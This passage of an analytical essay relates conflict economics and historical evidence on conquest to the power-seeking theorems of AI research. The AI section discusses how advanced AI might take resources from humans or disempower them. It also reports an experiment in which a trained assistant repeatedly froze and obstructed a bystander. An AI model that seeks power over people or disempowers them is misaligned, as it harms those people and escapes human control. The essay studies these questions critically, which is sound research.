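With secure property, party 1 would have had 400 and party 2 would have had 100. Without law, the less productive party 2 gains, while party 1 ends up with less than the 100 party 2 would have had on its own. This can happen without a battle, because party 1 may pay tribute instead. Skaperdas (1992) had already shown that one agent can dominate another while the two cooperate.

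The opportunity cost of control makes the more capable party less aggressive. But its rival's opportunity cost is still low, so the rival still has reason to fight. Even an agent that would do better to produce than to use force may therefore have to devote substantial resources to defence or give up much of what it makes.

In this example party 1 still gains from being more productive. If it had been only as productive as its neighbour, each would have ended with 50. Over longer periods, however, higher productivity can leave a party worse off. Skaperdas reports work by Gonzalez in which a country that adopts a superior technology can end up consuming less, so it would refuse the technology even if it were free.

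Skaperdas gives the conquests of settled states by Central Asian peoples as an example of the less productive side being stronger, but warns against treating this as a general law. If the two parties make goods that complement each other, or if they dislike risk, greater wealth brings more power. In those cases the less productive side is not necessarily the stronger one, although a rise in a party's productivity still tends to reduce its share.

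### Getting better at both

So far, a unit of fighting effort has been equally effective whichever side supplied it, so the more productive side has had no better weapons. Garfinkel and Skaperdas give a version of the contest success function that favours one side, which they use for cases such as a defender behind walls. This version can also be used to vary productive and coercive capability separately.

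In the next table, each party has 100 units of resources, party 1 is twice as productive as party 2, and *m* is 1. A lead at force of 4 means one unit of party 1's fighting effort counts as much as four of party 2's. Total income is 150 throughout.

| Party 1's lead at force | Fighting effort, party 1 / party 2 | Party 1's income | Party 2's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 / 62 | 62 | 88 |
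| 2 times | 37.5 / 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 4 times | 31 / 88 | 88 | 62 |
| 8 times | 25 / 100 | 100 | 50 |

Party 1 gets the larger share only when its lead at force is greater than its lead at production. If it is twice as good as the other party at both, the shares are equal. The equations give the same rule for other values of *m*, as long as both parties still produce something.

The table also shows that fighting effort is a poor measure of control. As party 1's weapons improve, it puts less effort into fighting but gets more of the income, while party 2 puts in more effort and gets less.

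Carter and Anderton ran an experiment, which Abbink describes, in which only one player, the defender, had output that the other could seize. The defender moved first. In theory, the attacker should only produce when attacks are ineffective, only attack once they are effective enough, and do some of both when they are more effective still. The researchers tested one level of effectiveness from each range. More than half of all outcomes matched the prediction exactly, and by the final rounds more than two thirds did. So a small improvement in weapons can lead a peaceful producer to stop producing and only attack, and further improvement can let it do both.

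A large advantage in fighting may also make compromise less attractive. Roman Sheremeta and co-authors modelled two parties who can toss a coin for a prize instead of fighting over it. In the model, near equals accept the coin toss, but a much stronger party refuses because it expects to win more than half the time by fighting. In the experiment that followed, however, the option of a coin toss reduced fighting even between very unequal players.

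### Rivals who give up

The contest success function in these models has the odd feature that a party putting nothing into fighting loses everything to an opponent that puts in any effort. So nobody in these models surrenders, and a party facing hopeless odds resists almost to its last unit of resources.

This may understate how profitable domination is. Suppose two parties have equal resources of 100 and equal productivity, but one is a hundred times better at force. At *m* = 1, the stronger party ends with 91, less than the 100 it would have if both sides' property were secure. The weaker party has spent 91 of its 100 units on resistance, so there is little left to take. The stronger party could take far more from a victim that surrendered and went back to work.

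Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, offered an alternative in which success depends on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio:

*p*<sub>1</sub> = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>*k*(*F*<sub>2</sub> − *F*<sub>1</sub>)</sup>).

The number *k* serves the same purpose as *m*. Here, a party that doesn't fight still keeps something. Hirshleifer thought this realistic where the losers have places to hide or the victor grows tired and distracted. Finding and carrying off every possession takes effort even when nobody resists.

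In one of Hirshleifer's examples, two parties compete for a fixed prize that is worth 400 to one and 100 to the other, with *k* = 0.04. The first spends about 66 on fighting and the second spends nothing. The first takes 93% of the prize and is left with 307 after subtracting what it spent. The second keeps 7%, which is worth 6.7 to it, more than it could get by resisting. If the prize is worth 100 to both, neither fights and each gets 50. So with the same *k*, equals stay at peace, but a party that wants the prize much more dominates the other while spending little relative to what it wins. Hirshleifer suggests that unequal fighting ability could have a similar effect.

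### More parties, and no second round

Most of these models have two parties. If ten equal parties contest one pool at *m* = 1, each puts 90% of its resources into fighting, compared with 50% when there are two. Most real societies fight less than this, partly because they have alliances, which the model leaves out. The usual contest success function assumes that the odds between any two parties don't depend on what a third one holds, so it can't represent a third party joining the weaker side. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that stable groups reduce total fighting.

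In the basic models, nobody can get rid of a rival, and this is the more serious omission for a very capable agent. The loser gives up its share of the income but keeps its land and labour, and both parties face the same contest again.

In the earlier example, the party that is four times as productive as its neighbour gets 83 and the neighbour gets 167. Suppose these are yearly incomes, and the more productive party could fight one war that would remove the loser for good. If it won, it could stop arming and make 400 a year, even if it took nothing from the neighbour. An even chance of that is worth 200 a year on average, much more than 83. The more productive party therefore has the stronger reason to end the contest permanently, even though it is the less warlike of the two in the basic model. An agreement that made its property safe would give it the 400 without the risk, but only if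 it could rely on the neighbour to keep the agreement.

The neighbour has no such motive, because it lives mostly off the other party's work and would lose that income by destroying that party. Higher productivity increases this difference. If the two were equally productive, each would get 50 a year from the contest and 100 without a rival, so an even chance of lasting victory would be worth no more than carrying on.

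*Fighting Against the Odds* models a milder case in which the winner gains an advantage in later fights. In models of a single fight, fighting is usually most intense between equals. When there are later fights to win, it can become more intense as the sides grow more unequal, and such unequal fights can last a long time. Garfinkel and Skaperdas likewise find that a party that cares enough about the future may choose war even when settling would leave it better off in the short run. An agent that plans further ahead may therefore be more willing to accept the losses of a war now to avoid spending on defence later.

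## What do the power-seeking theorems say about power over other agents?

In the last example, the more productive party had the stronger reason to get rid of its neighbour for good, but that result depended on the particular numbers. AI researchers and philosophers have tried to prove more generally that agents with almost any goal have reason to seek power. In most of these power-seeking theorems, power means what an agent can bring about for itself, not control over others. A hermit who learns to grow better potatoes can do more, yet controls nobody. The theorems are relevant to conquest and coercion only where an agent gets its extra options at someone else's expense.

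### A region the agent does not care about

An early theorem by Benson-Tilsen and Soares comes closest to describing dispossession. Their model divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent distributes its resources among the regions and acts in each one. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent scores each region's final state and adds up the scores. It is indifferent to a region if that region's score is the same whatever happens there.

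An agent that is indifferent to a region often won't leave it alone. The proof depends on a "cheap lunch", a plan for one region that gives back everything the agent puts in and produces something extra. For example, solar panels take energy to build but eventually generate more than that. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs nothing up front.

Suppose a cheap lunch uses only resources that the agent's plans for other regions leave idle. If the agent has no use for the extra resources, it may or may not take them, since it loses nothing either way. If they would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan takes resources from the region. This is also true for an agent that cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

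Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells, and each cell holds a 0, a 1 or an X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, though 1s may count more in some regions than in others.

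Suppose region A starts as 0 0 0 and region B starts as 1 0 1, which is the arrangement the people in B want. An agent that values only the 1s in A can get one 1 by burning one cell of A to switch another, or three by burning all of B instead. It still burns all of B if it values a 1 there less than half as much as a 1 in A. If it values B's 1s more than that, but less than A's, it spares them and burns the 0. If it values them more than A's, it turns B's 0 into a 1. The people in B lose 1 0 1 in each of these cases.

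The theorem is a good reply to Tipler, who expected powerful machines to ignore us. But it doesn't specify how the agent will get resources out of a region. It treats buying them and seizing them alike, because both bring in new resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think trade will be easier only if the machine is not much more powerful than all of humanity together. They note that each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds roughly another 100 million joules in living matter. Anyone who expects a machine to leave this energy alone would have to show that taking it uses more resources than it yields.

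The model can't settle that, because it assumes seizure is easy. A "cheap lunch" uses only idle resources, so the agent gives up no other use of them. The agent cares only about the final state, so it also loses nothing by waiting for a return. And each region responds only to what the agent does there, so people in B cannot bomb the agent's factories in A, and people in a third region cannot come to B's aid. The theorem therefore starts from the case described earlier for Armstrong's AI, in which the resources are worth more than what the agent gives up to take them, and it doesn't show whether growing capability brings that case about.

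### Counting places to go

The best-known theorem comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves between states along fixed routes and collects a reward in each state it visits. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*R*(*s*) is the reward in state *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the most total reward the agent could collect from *s* onward. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward one step later counts relative to a reward now. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the current state, and the fraction turns the total into an amount per step. The average runs over many possible reward functions, so a state has high power if it is a good starting point for many goals.

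Their main example is a small graph. From the start, the agent can shut down permanently or enter one of two rooms. The room on the right has two places where the agent can stay indefinitely. The room on the left also has two places, but the agent can stay in only one of them and can visit the other at most every second step.

The table gives the power of shutdown and of a place in each room when each reward is a random number between 0 and 1 and *γ* is close to 1. At shutdown the agent gets a single reward, which averages 1/2. In the right-hand room it gets the better of two rewards, which averages 2/3. There are 120 ways to assign the rewards 1 to 5 to the five places, and the last column shows in how many of them shutdown or each room is best for an agent that cares about its long-run average reward.

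| Choice | Power | Orders in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 1/2 | 28 |
| Left room | 7/12 | 30 |
| Right room | 2/3 | 56 |

The other 6 orders are ties. Fewer than a quarter favour shutting down. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one group of final destinations contains a copy of another group plus extra destinations, then for any reward function, reshuffling the rewards favours the larger group at least as often as the smaller.

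This graph contains no other agents, so the agent can avoid shutdown without having to stop anyone from shutting it down. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care enough about the distant future will tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they add that researchers don't yet formally understand whether, when or why seeking power in their sense disempowers other agents.

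The power-seeking results also show that an agent can do worse by seeking power. In one example, a longer road leads to three destinations and a shorter road leads to two of those. The longer road has more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but it is the better choice only a third of the time, when the agent wants the destination that the shorter road misses. Options are worth most to someone who hasn't decided what to do. A machine whose only goal is to compute the digits of pi may find people's computers useful, but it gains nothing from being able to choose an opera house's program.

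In an appendix, Turner and colleagues account for capability by measuring power by what an agent knows how to do. In this example, there are two destinations on the left and three on the right, but two of those on the right can each be reached by only one move out of an astronomical number. With the same random rewards as before, a beginner who moves at random has a power of 1/2. An agent that can find everything except the two hidden destinations has 3/4, and one that can find all five has 5/6. Learning therefore increases the agent's power without taking anything from anyone else.

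Learning also changes which way an agent should go. The half-trained agent can reach two destinations on the left and only one on the right, but the expert can reach more on the right. Similarly, a city may offer an agent little until it learns to organise the people there, and a great deal afterwards. If the agent then learns to do without people's help, the city may offer it little except land.

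### Agents that do not choose perfectly

The theorem discussed so far covers only agents that choose perfectly in a world they can fully observe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that neither condition is necessary. In the paper's version of Pac-Man, the player can die immediately by running into a ghost, or survive and get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to rank these three outcomes, and death ranks first in only two of them. In the other four, the player does best by surviving.

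The theorems depend on the agent being retargetable, meaning that someone can change what it pursues by changing its settings. Suppose that each setting that makes it choose death can be rearranged into *n* different settings that make it choose survival, and that no two death settings can be rearranged into the same survival setting. Then settings that favour survival outnumber those that favour death by at least *n* to one. This holds for a perfect optimiser with *n* = 2. It also holds, with *n* = 5, for a simple rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only on a 1. It fails for a rule that always chooses death, because changing the settings makes no difference.

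Turner and Tadepalli expect training methods to produce more retargetable agents as they improve, partly because people want systems they can direct to many tasks. They speculate that such agents would eventually take power from humanity. The first claim is plausible, but the theorem gives the second little support. In the Pac-Man example, even an agent that picks its outcome at random satisfies the theorem, because two of the three outcomes involve staying alive. Pac-Man also gives up nothing by turning away from the ghost, whereas overpowering people takes effort, and counting outcomes does not show how much effort an agent would spend.

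### What the counts leave out

The counts also depend on what one treats as a separate outcome. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. The agent might do the same thing, such as counting sheep, in more than one of these states. Suppose Dreamland has 96 places to stay and the two rooms have four between them. The highest reward then falls in Dreamland in 96 out of 100 cases, so most agents should go there and stay.

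If this argument works, people can make AI safe by building Dreamland. If it fails because a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep and another, then we can infer little about what agents will do from the number of outcomes. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to the second view.

The same problem arises in deciding whether to remove people. If each thing people might do counts as a separate outcome, a world with people offers far more outcomes than one without them. Thorstad reports that Gallow, who accepts that agents may tend to keep their options open, similarly argues that disempowering humans may close off options because it leaves fewer agents to interact with.

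Thorstad also questions the step from what holds for most reshuffled goals to what holds for the goals an agent will really have. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those numbers were swapped, he would prefer to rob her. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, the great majority of reshufflings favour some crime, but this hardly makes him more likely to commit one. He didn't get his values by shuffling, and an AI doesn't get its goals from training that way either. Turner and colleagues grant that designers try to specify good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find any that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. How reassuring Thorstad's point is therefore depends on how reliably training produces the intended goals, which none of these theorems addresses.

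### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney drops most of the assumptions about rewards and environments. His agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. Each plan it could follow gives it a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. One position offers more power than another if it offers a larger set of lotteries. To represent complete ignorance of the agent's goals, he treats them as drawn at random, in a way that treats all outcomes alike and rules out no set of goals.

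If a position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If its set of lotteries is larger in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Money might enlarge the set in this way, because it improves the odds of almost any project. Staying alive also roughly fits, since a living agent can usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

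Gallow has objected that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney replies that the results also bear on whether an agent will take risks to gain power. If a position is better whatever an agent's goals are, any agent that isn't indifferent between outcomes will accept some sufficiently small risk to reach it. But the theorem doesn't specify how small the risk must be, which one would need to know to predict a war.

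Tarsney then proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals tend to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent must press one of two buttons. The first lets it rule out one outcome of its choice and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make one outcome of its choice three times as likely as each of the others.

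| Agent | Value of the first button | Value of the second button |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent presses the first button to avoid the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent presses the second for a better chance of the one good outcome. Unless we know which kind of agent is more common, we can't tell which button offers more power in a sense that predicts behaviour. The kind of control an agent wants over other people varies in the same way. An agent that is content with almost any outcome may only want to stop its neighbours from causing a disaster, while one with a single ambitious project may want to direct their work.

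### When absolute power is within reach

This problem doesn't arise for absolute power. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so it has every lottery available to it. No agent that cares only about outcomes would prefer a different position, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that the theorems predict the most about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. They predict much less about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power, and where seeking it is dangerous and rules out attractive alternatives such as a quiet private life.

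This is the clearest reason in the theorems to expect greater capability to make control more attractive, because a more capable agent is more likely to succeed. But Tarsney allows for exceptions when seeking power has large downsides, or when the agent can already expect very good results without it, which higher productivity makes more likely.

Suppose absolute power is worth 1 to an agent, a failed attempt to gain it is worth 0, and a peaceful life is worth *v*. If an attempt succeeds with probability *s*, the agent should try only when *s* exceeds *v*. The following numbers are invented.

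| Agent | Chance of success, *s* | Value of peace, *v* | Makes the attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.05 | 0.2 | No |
| Better at force | 0.5 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Better at force and production | 0.5 | 0.8 | No |
| Almost certain to win | 0.99 | 0.8 | Yes |

As in the first worked example, the answer depends on which kind of capability grows faster. Unlike in that example, once success is almost certain, only an agent that already gets almost everything it wants will hold back.

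How close *v* comes to 1 depends on the agent's goals and on what it can get without force. An agent that wants one warm house may already have all it wants. For a machine that wants endless computing power, *v* might also be close to 1 if nobody opposed its expansion into space. Yudkowsky puts Earth's share of the Sun's output at 4.5 ten-billionths. If the machine had all the rest, and would lose everything if it tried to take Earth's share and failed, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure would be enough to deter it. But a machine that runs the rest of the solar system might face an even smaller risk.

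### Would help and will do

Thorstad argues that writers on AI risk often fail to distinguish the claim that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals from the claim that agents will pursue power. He adds that arguments for catastrophe, such as Joe Carlsmith's argument that badly aligned AI systems would have incentives to seek power over people, depend on the still stronger claim that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

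Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An AI might have similar scruples, so a proof that power would be useful to it does not show that it will seize power.

This is a good objection to forecasts about AI systems in general, but it has less force against an agent that values control only as a means and has no scruples about taking it. Such an agent might still leave the bank alone because the guards are good or because honest work pays better. But its restraint depends on risk and reward, so it could disappear if the guards left. Thorstad's scruples would still restrain him then, so his example gives no reason to trust an agent that has none.

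### Does one agent's power reduce another's?

An agent can seek power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but if any one of them asked for something else, the rest would agree. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't give way, because one person can then be sure of getting their choice only if the others can't block it. He leaves it to future work to show formally when agents with many different goals would have reason to disempower each other.

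The friends have absolute power only because of how the others happen to behave, and none could guarantee a mushroom pizza if another began to insist on anchovies. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) builds this difference into a model with two parties, a person and an AI that can only give advice. The person follows the advice some fraction *ε* of the time and otherwise acts on their own plan. Oberman measures the person's power by what they can guarantee for each possible goal, whatever the AI says.

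Suppose a person can spend each evening walking, worth 1 to them, or watching television, worth 0. If they follow the adviser 30% of the time (*ε* = 0.3), the most they can guarantee is an average of 0.7 an evening. If the adviser is kind, it will recommend the walk and they will get 1, but the extra 0.3 depends on its kindness. Oberman proves that as *ε* rises, the value the person can guarantee never rises, whatever their goal, and the range of futures the adviser can bring about never shrinks. The proof assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person might have done anyway.

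This is close to the kind of link between two agents' power that Tarsney asked for, but it covers a special case. Every decision the adviser makes is one that the person doesn't, so the setup ensures that one gains influence only when the other loses it. Many other kinds of power don't work this way. For example, two farmers can both learn to grow more wheat without either losing control over their own land.

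*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment where the conflict isn't built in. A simulated user, a bystander and an AI assistant share a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal, and a new goal appears whenever one of them arrives. The researchers trained the assistant to help only the user. One version learned to increase the user's empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions over the next three steps affect where they end up. Another inferred the user's goal and helped them reach it.

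Yang and colleagues counted the assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander had less empowerment than it would have had with an assistant that acted at random. They tried four sets of abilities, with 100 random layouts for each. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's goal |
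|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without a body on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

No version of the assistant had a goal involving the bystander, yet each often got in the bystander's way. Sometimes the assistant stopped on the bystander's goal. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant left the box there because moving it didn't help the user. When the goal-trained version could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time, it did so repeatedly whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment-trained version expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to stop those movements.

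They also prove a theorem about when this happens. An action is a trade-off if it increases the user's empowerment and reduces the bystander's. If the assistant chooses trade-offs often enough that the bystander's losses exceed any gains from the assistant's other actions, the bystander ends up with less empowerment overall. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses, but it draws attention to how often an agent chooses trade-offs, which the counting theorems leave out.

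Disempowerment did not rise steadily with capability in these figures. The drop from 56% to 31% is hard to interpret, however, because the assistant gained the ability to move any box but also lost its body, so it could no longer stand in anyone's way. The baseline also changes, because a random assistant that can freeze people will presumably sometimes freeze the bystander. That makes it easier for a trained assistant to look harmless, and may explain part of the 27%. The contrast between 27% and 96% is more reliable because both versions had the same abilities. It suggests that giving an agent a new means of control can have a large effect or almost none, depending on whether the other person's freedom gets in the way of the agent's goal.

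The bystander in these tests never learns to resist or to offer the assistant anything, so the assistant loses nothing by ignoring them. Yang and colleagues also tried training the assistant to increase both people's empowerment equally. In 106 layouts where the user-only version had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, so an assistant whose only objective is to help the user would not behave this way.

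## Do richer and more advanced states conquer less?

Unlike the bystander in that experiment, countries can fight back and sell things. Over the past two centuries the strongest countries have become far more productive and far better armed, so the history of conquest offers some evidence about which change has affected conquest more. Conquest was common for many centuries, but today the most powerful countries leave alone several small states that they could overrun and whose wealth is mostly oil. Coe and Markowitz (2021) start from this puzzle in *Crude Calculations*. An oilfield keeps producing whoever owns it, so these cases can't be explained by the view, held by many scholars, that conquest declined because modern economies are hard to loot.

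### Tractors and tanks

Coe and Markowitz look instead at the productivity of the would-be conqueror. As in the first worked example, higher productivity has two opposite effects. It raises the opportunity cost of the resources the country sends to war, but reduces how much it has to send.

Whether rising productivity makes conquest more or less profitable depends on whether a country invests in civilian or military innovation. Civilian inventions mostly raise the value of what soldiers could have produced at home, while military inventions mostly reduce the number of soldiers a war needs. Coe and Markowitz document that investment in innovation has gone mainly to civilian uses since at least 1950, so they expect rising productivity to have made conquest less profitable.

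But spending is an imperfect guide to results. A small research budget might produce a decisive weapon, and armies also use civilian inventions. Both sides in Ukraine have dropped grenades from hobby drones. So the argument needs evidence from the cost of actual wars.

### The price of Persian Gulf oil

Coe and Markowitz estimate how profitable it would be for Iraq and the United States, two countries of very different productivity, to conquer the oil and gas reserves of the Persian Gulf, a very tempting prize. Both effects of productivity appear in the results, but the rise in opportunity cost is larger, so higher productivity reduces the profit. The reduction is large enough that they judge conquest generally unprofitable for today's high-productivity states.

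Nobody can know what a war that never happened would have cost, so Coe and Markowitz use cost analyses of comparable wars to set bounds on the profit. These bounds can show whether conquest pays, even without a precise estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the oil is worth between 80 and 120 and that taking it would cost between 130 and 250. Even at the highest value and lowest cost, conquest would lose 10. If the cost were between 60 and 110 instead, the result could range from a profit of 60 to a loss of 30, and the bounds would not settle the question.

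A conqueror also profits only if other countries let it keep the oil. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out the next year. Iraq and the United States also differ in more than productivity. Iraq could drive its tanks to Kuwait, while American forces had to cross an ocean, so comparing the two countries can't separate the effect of distance from that of wealth.

The wars used to estimate the costs may also differ too much from a war to seize oil. An army that wanted only the oilfields could ignore most of the cities, although it might meet fiercer resistance if its aim were obvious. The calculation also covers the whole country, and a ruler who keeps the oil money while conscripts bear the losses may gain from a war that makes the country poorer.

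The choice of prize also matters. A barrel of oil sells for much the same price whoever owns it, so a more productive conqueror gives up more to get it but gains little extra from having it. If the conqueror's own technology had made the prize more valuable, the gain might have kept up with the cost, as in the earlier example of the slave with a machine.

### Why empires grew and then ended

The first industrial countries conquered a great deal of territory, which is surprising if productivity discourages conquest. Britain industrialised first and went on to rule the largest empire in history.

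The political scientist Erik Gartzke and the economist Dominic Rohner have an explanation that allows for both facts. In *To conquer or compel* (2010), they argue that development makes a state more able to project power but less willing to fight over certain things. They use similar reasoning in a 2011 article on imperialism and decolonisation to explain why empires rise and fall. A new technology, such as the steamship or the machine gun, gives a few countries a large military lead, and they expand. The lead then shrinks as military technology spreads to the people they rule, and wages rise at home, so soldiers and officials cost more.

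Those two causes could produce an endless cycle in which each breakthrough starts another round of conquest. But Gartzke and Rohner add a third cause that works in only one direction. As economies develop, they gain less from seizing land, minerals and capital. On this account, the European empires of the twentieth century ended for good because no later lead in weapons could restore the value of what they had taken.

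The theory fits the distinction between absolute and relative capability. In the nineteenth century, industrial countries had a huge military lead over their opponents, which made conquest easy even though their workers were already productive by the standards of the time. A century later their workers were far more productive, but their opponents had rifles and explosives too.

Gartzke (2023), in *Economic Freedom, Development and Casualties in Interstate Conflict*, explains that occupation becomes much more expensive as a country develops because holding down a population takes a lot of labour, and wages rise. Meanwhile the prices of basic goods have tended to fall, so the occupier pays increasing amounts to extract less value. The part of the argument about labour costs would weaken if machines could do the occupying, since they would not need rising wages, although using them this way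 would still mean giving up their other uses.

### Can a ruthless conqueror make it pay?

In his 1996 book *Does Conquest Pay?*, the political scientist Peter Liberman disputed the claim that conquest now yields little. He argued that modern industrial societies are more profitable to conquer than poor ones because they have more to take, and that a sufficiently ruthless conqueror could take it.

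Most scholars had assumed that nationalism would turn any such conquest into a quagmire, with strikes, sabotage and guerrilla war consuming the profits. Liberman replied that resistance depends on how the occupier behaves. He studied five occupations:

- Belgium and Luxembourg under Germany, 1914–1918
- the Ruhr and Rhineland, 1923–1924
- the Japanese empire, 1910–1945
- Western Europe under the Nazis, 1940–1944
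- Eastern Europe under the Soviet Union, 1945–1989

He concluded that conquest paid little in Belgium and in the first phase of the Ruhr occupation because the occupiers were not ruthless enough. The Nazis were ruthless and extracted a great deal.

Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, accepts that Liberman damaged the quagmire theory but raises two objections. The first is that Liberman could study only countries that an invader had managed to conquer and then tried to exploit. A population that gives in easily during an invasion will probably give in easily afterwards. The Nazis exploited France without much trouble after it fell in 1940, but they might have had far more trouble in Britain if they had managed to land there.

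The other objection concerns the Soviet Union, Liberman's only case after the Second World War. The Soviets took substantial resources from East Germany just after the war, but little from the other countries they occupied. Brooks cites a RAND study that put the cost of the Soviet empire at up to 3% of Soviet output in 1980, with 64% of that, or nearly 2% of output, going to Eastern Europe. As late as 1988, a report shocked the Soviet premier by estimating the subsidy to the East European allies at $17 billion a year.

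Liberman knew about the subsidies but argued that they were smaller than what the East Europeans spent on their own armies, which added to Soviet power. Brooks doubts that those armies would have fought loyally. He also points out that East Europeans may have stayed quiet because of the Soviet troops stationed there. The cost of control depends heavily on how many of those troops were there to face the inhabitants rather than NATO, and nobody can say how many were.

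The length of an occupation may matter as much as its ruthlessness. The Nazis held Western Europe for about four years, and the Soviet Union also gained the most from East Germany in its first few years there. An occupier can fund a short occupation by taking existing stocks of machinery, metal and food. Over decades, it has to get people to keep producing, and the Soviet Union ended up paying them.

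Brooks then lists four changes that make the most advanced economies less rewarding to seize. Production is now spread across more countries, firms depend more on alliances with other firms, foreign investment is easier, and more of the economy depends on knowledge. An invader that captures a car plant may find that the engines come from abroad. A company that can buy a factory in another country has less need of conquest to get one. Brooks doesn't think any one of these changes is decisive. He expects them to matter only where they have gone furthest, so they do little to protect an oil state.

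Liberman's findings conflict less with those of Coe and Markowitz than they seem to. His accounting leaves out the cost of winning the war and any retaliation by other countries. According to Brooks, Liberman himself was willing to admit that conquest typically doesn't pay once these are included. So a conqueror could profit from an occupied country each year and still never recover the cost of conquering it. But his cases suggest that occupation can't be relied on to become a quagmire. If a state could win its wars cheaply enough and had no scruples about how it ruled, a modern economy would be worth conquering.

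### Is it the attacker's wealth or the target's?

These arguments imply that different countries are safe. A country becomes safer through its own development if modern economies are hard to exploit, and through its neighbours' development if rich states lose interest in conquest.

In *Prosperous pacifists*, Gartzke and Rohner examine pairs of states, treating each member separately as a possible attacker and a possible target. They find that the possible attacker's development discourages territorial conflict, while the target's does not. Getting rich therefore does little to protect a weak country, at least through this effect.

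Knutsen and colleagues (2009) also find that rich countries are less likely than poor ones to attack their neighbours. But in their model the effect of one side's wealth depends on the other's, so two rich countries seldom fight each other. They studied war in general, not just fights over territory, which may explain some of the difference in results. They add that large, poor countries are attractive targets for many kinds of attacker.

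Neither result implies that conflict falls steadily as states develop. In *Violent Adolescence*, Boehmer and Sobek (2005) studied militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, using data on all states from 1870 to 1992. As they had predicted, states at an intermediate level of development were the most likely both to start disputes and to take part in them, including disputes over territory and those that caused battle deaths. High development also weakened the tendency of military power and population growth to lead to conflict.

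Boehmer and Sobek argue that the poorest states would gain the most from new territory but can't project force, while the richest depend on services and trade and have little use for land. States in the middle can project force and still have reason to want territory.

Coe and Markowitz's two effects can produce the same pattern even if the value of land stays constant. Suppose a province is worth 10. A poor state needs 20 units of effort to take it, each worth 1 in production. A middling state needs 4 units worth 2 each, and a rich one needs 2 units worth 8 each. To conquer the province, they would give up production worth 20, 8 and 16 respectively, so only the middling state would profit. These numbers are invented, but the pattern will appear whenever early development raises a country's military effectiveness faster than its wages and later development does the reverse.

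Gartzke lists several older studies that looked for a link between income per person and war and found no significant one. They may have missed a real link. If war becomes more common as income rises and then less common at higher incomes, a straight line fitted to the data can come out flat. The line can also come out flat if rich states fight less over one kind of issue and more over another.

The kind of wealth seems to matter too. States that earn at least a tenth of their national income from net oil exports enter militarised disputes at a rate over 50% higher than other states. Oil money can pay for an army without making the soldiers' civilian work more productive, so it makes war easier to fund while adding little to the output a state gives up by fighting. Other explanations are possible, such as the kind of leader who comes to power in an oil state. *A Modern Peace?* (2016) measures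 industrial development by the structure of a state's economy, not just its income, and finds that more industrialised states are significantly less likely to get into conflicts. Its explanation is that such states gain more from investing at home than from conquest.

These findings are all correlations, and rich states have more in common than wealth. Most of the rich, service-based economies in Boehmer and Sobek's data come from the decades after 1945, when many of them were democracies and American allies. That could explain why they didn't attack each other. It explains less well why they stopped taking land from poor countries, since several of them had done so a few decades earlier, when they were already partly democratic.

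### From territory to policy

Rich states still use force. Gartzke and Rohner find that high-income states fight less often to seize territory or other tangible assets, but more often to impose their preferred policies on others and to police the global commons, such as the open sea. High-income states also fight further from home.

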